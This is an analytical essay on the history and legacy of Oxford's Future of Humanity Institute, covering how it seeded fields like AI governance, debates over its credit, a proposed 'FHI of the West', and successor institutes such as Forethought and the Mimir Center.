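According to its *History of GPI*, the Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, a little over 15 months after FHI. The institute gives no reason there. The Faculty may not have forced it out, since institutes also close when funding ends or their leaders move on. GPI's conventional habits probably helped it keep hiring while FHI could not, but it lasted only seven years, compared with FHI's nineteen.

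FHI's old neighbour, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, has outlasted them both and is now the Uehiro Oxford Institute. The University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute* describes Roger Crisp handing over to a successor after three years in charge. Practical ethics is an established part of philosophy, so the centre never had to persuade a philosophy faculty that its subject belonged there.

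## How topics became fields and organisations, and whether FHI can be copied

Most of FHI's subjects had no established place in any faculty. FHI studied them hoping others would take them up, so that it could move on. Sandberg compares this to raising seedlings in a greenhouse and planting them out.

### From neglected topic to field

As he describes it, the cycle has five steps:

1. Notice an important topic that hardly anyone is studying.
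2. Produce a result, even a modest one, to show that progress is possible.
3. Bring people together and write a research agenda, so that newcomers know what there is to do.
4. Attract more good researchers and, with luck, funders.
5. Let the field go once it can survive without you, and start on the next topic.

The second step matters most for topics that sound silly, as many of FHI's did. AI researchers doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, for example, so FHI's members began publishing at AI conferences. Sceptics find it harder to dismiss a technical paper that reviewers in their own field have accepted than a philosopher's warning.

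### AI governance

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should handle powerful AI. FHI came to it through AI safety. Its researchers realised that even if somebody worked out how to build safe AI, the people building AI might not use the method.

An early result was a mathematical model that Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In it, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. If the winner takes everything, the teams have a reason to choose speed over caution. The model let researchers study these incentives without knowing how the technology would work.

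Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. He also wrote the first research agenda (Sandberg lists it under 2017, but a footnote dates it to 2018). Sandberg says the field then had "a name, a plan, and a home". A 2017 workshop on how criminals and hostile states might use AI led to a widely read report the next year. Also in 2018, Jeffrey Ding published a study of China's AI capabilities that corrected several common misconceptions. Other members proposed a "windfall clause" to spread the gains from advanced AI beyond the companies that build it, and looked for lessons in the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War.

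The programme became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It had followed the first four steps of the cycle closely, but Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions, which is different from FHI letting it go because it was ready. The freeze also made it hard for FHI to start the next topic properly. FHI began a programme on digital minds, which studied questions such as whether AI systems could have moral status, but it couldn't rebuild a team as large as the one it had lost.

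Sandberg says GovAI has had "great success" and is one of the leading institutions in its field. He was a colleague of its founders and gives no measure of success, so his praise is weak evidence that it succeeded. The benefit of leaving FHI is clearer, because GovAI was already independent when the Faculty let FHI's last contracts lapse, and a team that had stayed would probably have closed with FHI.

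### Topics that went another way

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as software. FHI held a workshop on it in May 2007 and published a roadmap in 2008. Sandberg admits that the field is still small and specialised but says it has grown steadily. Many of the original participants returned for another workshop in Oxford in 2023. Much of the practical progress came from neuroscientists and microscope builders outside FHI, and some of them would surely have done the same work without the roadmap.

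FHI wound down its work on human enhancement even though it was a success by ordinary academic standards, with widely cited papers and edited volumes that became standard references. By about 2010 its researchers thought the subject would matter less than AI or global catastrophes, and the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. A normal department would have had little reason to stop. The decision is probably the best evidence that FHI followed its own rule of working where it could add most, although the EU grant for the work had also ended by then.

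Sandberg calls the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded at Cambridge in 2012, a sibling of FHI, though it is often mentioned alongside FHI's offshoots. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to set it up while he was still FHI's administrator, and became its first executive director. FHI supplied a crucial person and a shared subject, but the centre belonged to another university and developed independently.

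Some offshoots were closer to accidents. In 2006 FHI helped start *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that later led to LessWrong. A programme on future technology produced a famous estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation, and the work continued in another Oxford programme. Sandberg and Peter Eckersley, a research associate, started the AI Objectives Institute while putting off a joint paper.

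### The Research Scholars Programme

From 2018, the Research Scholars Programme, led by Cotton-Barratt, brought promising young researchers to the institute for two years each. They learned from the institute's members and contributed to its work.

A programme like this can help a new field more than another senior appointment would. A young field has no degree courses, so people need another way to learn which questions are open and which approaches have already failed. Scholars who leave after two years also take this knowledge elsewhere. Ough gives an example from AI safety, where two research scholars worked with Owain Evans, a researcher at FHI, on a test of whether AI models give truthful answers, and major developers still use it.

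The programme recruited for less than three years before the freeze stopped FHI from taking new scholars in late 2020. Sandberg says the junior researchers who left have "gone on to great things", but he doesn't say how many there were or where they went, and people good enough to win a place might have done well anyway. Still, the programme may be the easiest part of FHI to copy, because it needs a few good mentors and a fixed sum of money rather than a permanent institute.

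### How much credit FHI deserves

Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, commented under the forum copy of Sandberg's report with a list of 14 ideas for which he thinks FHI can claim significant credit. One is the information hazard, a true piece of information that can do harm if it spreads. Another is the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful action becomes more likely as more people are able to take it. Suppose that publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus would be harmful, and that each person able to publish it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be good. If only one person can publish it, the risk is 5%. If ten people can, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. So well-meaning people should hesitate when others with the same information have chosen not to act.

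Moorhouse also credits FHI with helping to create AI governance, the case for guarding against engineered pandemics, and perhaps a future field of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom did a lot to turn the question of whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration into a research topic. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from a careers charity close to effective altruism, goes too far in saying that researchers such as these two pioneered the idea, since philosophers and novelists had raised it decades earlier.

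The forum user Arepo, who doubted that Moorhouse's list would impress an ordinary philosophy faculty, also argued that Bostrom's fame outside academia rested on a handful of papers. Arepo wrote that this fame might make Bostrom a good public communicator but didn't obviously justify supporting a whole institute indefinitely. A defender replied that Bostrom's work had reached kings and that former members held important jobs at very large companies. Another reader pointed out that influence differs from prestige, because people can use an idea for years without knowing who came up with it.

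Arepo is partly right about how the list would look to a faculty, but a philosophy faculty would recognise at least two of its items, the reversal test and moral trade, as ordinary, good philosophy. Both appeared in *Ethics*, a leading journal. The reversal test checks for bias in favour of the status quo. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise some human trait is asked whether it would be good to lower it, and if they say no, they have to explain why the present level is best. Moral trade is a deal between people with different values that leaves the world better by both their standards.

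The dates are a bigger problem for FHI's claim. Sandberg includes existential risk and astronomical waste among the concepts "originally invented at FHI", but his footnotes date Bostrom's papers on them to 2002 and 2003, before the institute existed. He also says that Eric Drexler pioneered exploratory engineering (working out from known physics what future machines could do) at FHI, but Drexler was already known for it when he joined in 2011. FHI gave Bostrom and Drexler time and colleagues to develop ideas they already had, which was valuable.

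Elsewhere Sandberg is more modest, writing that FHI was often not the only early actor and that many of its outside associates did "the lion's share" of the field-building. FHI gave them a stable place to visit, argue and meet one another. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he says people easily overlook this role as a meeting place, and that it is too early to judge what FHI was worth. Nobody can test what would have happened without FHI, but a fair guess is that most of these fields would have appeared anyway, only later, and that AI governance owes FHI more than most because its first agenda and first large team came from there.

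### Advice for imitators

At the end of his lessons, Sandberg tells would-be founders to ask first which important topics their organisation should aim at. His reason, given in an earlier chapter, is that in many areas the best option is worth several times as much as the next best. Suppose one topic is worth 100 and another 20, and you can't tell which is which. Choosing blindly gets you 60 on average, while finding out first gets you 100, so finding out is worth up to 40, half the difference between the topics' values. If the topics were worth 100 and 90, it would be worth at most 5.

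This is good advice, but FHI didn't entirely follow it. AI became its main subject several years after the institute opened, because one chapter of Bostrom's book kept growing. A founder who had fixed the topics in 2005 would probably have given AI a smaller place. It seems better to choose an initial topic carefully but expect to be wrong about it, and Sandberg does allow for priorities to change.

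The unnamed member he quotes is more doubtful that FHI can be copied. The member says that FHI depended on a few rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that its "secret sauce" was not its structure. In the member's view, a manager who reproduced only the structure would be running a "cargo cult". The phrase comes from stories of Pacific islanders who built imitation airstrips after the Second World War in the hope that planes would bring goods again. But the member also thinks copying has become easier in some ways, because FHI proved that such an institute could exist and its culture has spread to other groups.

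It is also unclear whether anyone needs another FHI. Before the closure, Bostrom wrote on his website that this kind of work now had much broader support and that FHI had "basically served out its purpose". Flynn thought FHI's mission was safe because dozens of organisations had taken it up.

### An "FHI of the West"

Oliver Habryka disagreed. He heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong and has a campus in Berkeley, California. Within two days of the closure he posted *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"* (2024), arguing that people who wanted to think about humanity's future in an open-ended way no longer had anywhere to do it together. He asked researchers, founders and funders to fill in a form if they might join or support a successor.

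Habryka quoted Sandberg's six points on what made FHI work, but left out the warning about cargo cults that follows them. He added two things from a conversation with Bostrom: a strong culture that helps people decide what to work on, and the practical competence to handle visas, fundraising and new projects. He was confident that he could raise money and run the place, but less sure that enough excellent researchers would come.

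Cotton-Barratt replied that he would be more hopeful about a plan that started from present circumstances. FHI had once been one of the only places where people could seriously discuss these topics, so anyone interested knew to go there. Oxford's name had also helped it get meetings with outsiders. A new institute in Berkeley would have neither advantage.

He also thought Habryka should begin by looking for research leads. At FHI, Bostrom had cut short discussions of things that didn't matter, turned away people who would add only a little, and attracted visitors who wanted to talk to him. A new institute would need someone to do the same, so Cotton-Barratt suggested listing the 10 to 30 people who might be able to and trying to persuade one or more of them. He saw Habryka as a natural head of the institute but was mildly pessimistic about him as the only research lead. Another commenter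 objected that Bell Labs and other great research institutions had done well without star researchers in charge. Cotton-Barratt answered that the research lead needn't run the institute. This seems the most useful suggestion in the thread, because FHI's director was much better at research than at management.

He also suggested starting with short gatherings, because few people will move to another city to join something that doesn't exist yet, but many would come for a week or two. If that went well, Lightcone could offer paid visits of one to three months, and only then consider a permanent group. He added that it might never need one, since a steady supply of new people could be more productive.

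Cotton-Barratt then compared FHI with Constellation, a Berkeley research centre where many people work on AI safety. He imagined somebody arriving at each with a model of how aliens might build advanced AI. He guessed that people at Constellation would chat about it for fifteen minutes over lunch and go back to work. At FHI, four people might have spent three hours on it at a whiteboard, and one of them would have offered to draft a paper. He also thought it would have been easier at FHI to question whether AI was dangerous.

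Someone who worked at Constellation replied that the main difference was people's jobs. FHI paid researchers to follow their own questions, while most people at Constellation had been hired to do something else. Cotton-Barratt accepted that jobs mattered, but thought they mattered mostly through the culture they created, since even people at FHI with other duties used to join in. If so, an institute that wants FHI's habits has to put clever people in one building and also give enough of them free time, which is expensive.

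Another commenter objected to the name, writing that Lightcone shouldn't use FHI's brand because it came from a Berkeley tradition that had often been in tension with FHI's. Habryka agreed at once and said he would drop the name before any launch. He had meant it as a joke, after American colleges that call themselves "the Harvard of the West". He also planned to do some things differently from FHI, such as publishing blog posts instead of books, because AI was moving so fast.

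The plan doesn't seem to have led to a new institute. Habryka had presented it only as something he was investigating. The replies suggest it was hard because, although plenty of people wanted such a place, no one in the thread settled who would lead its research.

### Several institutes, and a time limit

In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg hopes for several organisations like FHI rather than one replacement. He wants them to think differently from one another, so that they can criticise each other and some will survive if others fail. This is his remedy for the shared model of the world that he thinks FHI challenged too little.

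Having separate institutes only works if they are independent in practice. In 2022 FHI and the non-profits in its building had high hopes of funding from the same donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Ough describes staff travelling back and forth to the Bahamas, where he was planning his philanthropy, until his business collapsed that autumn and damaged the reputation of everyone associated with him. Institutes that share funders and recruit from the same circle can fail together, and they are likely to have the same blind spots.

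Sandberg also passes on a friend's idea that every organisation should close after 20 years and start again only if it is still useful. FHI lasted 19 years, so the rule would hardly have changed its lifespan. It could have made the ending better, because staff who know the closing date can finish projects or arrange for them to continue elsewhere. But people would be reluctant to join in the last few years, and a good institute would have to spend time rebuilding itself for no reason. Rockefeller University, which opened in 1901, would have had to do this in the early 1920s, before it made most of its discoveries. A serious outside review every ten years or so would probably catch most of the institutes that are no longer useful, with less disruption.

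Sandberg doubts that universities are the best place for the research he wants to do. He dislikes how academic incentives and evaluation steer people towards the wrong work, and points to alternatives such as think tanks and research start-ups. If FHI had left the university, it would have avoided its quarrel with the Faculty but lost the Oxford name, which probably mattered more in 2005, when its topics sounded stranger, than it would for a new institute now.

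### The successors in 2026

Sandberg hoped that the Mimir Center in Stockholm would become something like FHI for northern Europe. The center is part of the Institute for Futures Studies, an academic institute outside any university. It studies a similar range of topics to FHI, including space, social collapse, decisions under great uncertainty and emulated minds. In 2025 the center published Jebari and Adler's *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper on whether humanity is passing through a period of unusually high extinction risk.

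The Mimir Center has kept FHI's breadth but also its dependence on short-term funding, and it may not last. Its project page, the Institute for Futures Studies' *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research*, gives its duration as 2023 to 2025. Karim Jebari, its former leader, describes it in the past tense on his staff page, *Karim Jebari*, though he is still developing a board game for policymakers as part of it. The institute's *The technology futures and limits project* lists Sandberg's own project there, on the limits of future technology, for 2025 only.

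Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which became a registered company in August 2023, eight months before FHI closed. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. His press page, *Media resources and contact information*, lists him as Director of Research. The company's registered director in 2024 was Toby Newberry, who had worked at FHI and GPI, so Bostrom seems to have adopted the split between research and management that FHI discussed too late. Bostrom writes on his website that he is mostly thinking about AI. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes his new working paper on when to build superintelligence as a case for cautious acceleration, a change from his earlier emphasis on caution. The Initiative keeps FHI's central subject and its best-known thinker, but it is less clear whether he has many colleagues there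 who argue with him.

Forethought, a research non-profit that studies how society should prepare for very rapid progress in AI, looks the healthiest of the three. According to Forethought's *Careers*, it was hiring researchers and operations staff in the summer of 2026. Moorhouse now works there, and Forethought's *Fin Moorhouse* lists his articles on space debris and, with MacAskill, on what a flourishing future would require. So Forethought keeps some of FHI's range. It also wants to help start new organisations.

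But Forethought is more tightly organised than FHI was. Its job advertisement, *(Senior) Research Fellow*, promises weekly meetings with the director, regular feedback and a team to turn research into action. In a comment on the forum post *a personal take on why you should work at forethought maybe*, someone who appears to work there warns that it might not suit people who do their best work purely out of curiosity. It might not have suited Sandberg, who wrote a paper about a planet of blueberries. Forethought will probably waste less effort than FHI did, but it may also be less likely to find a subject nobody was looking for.
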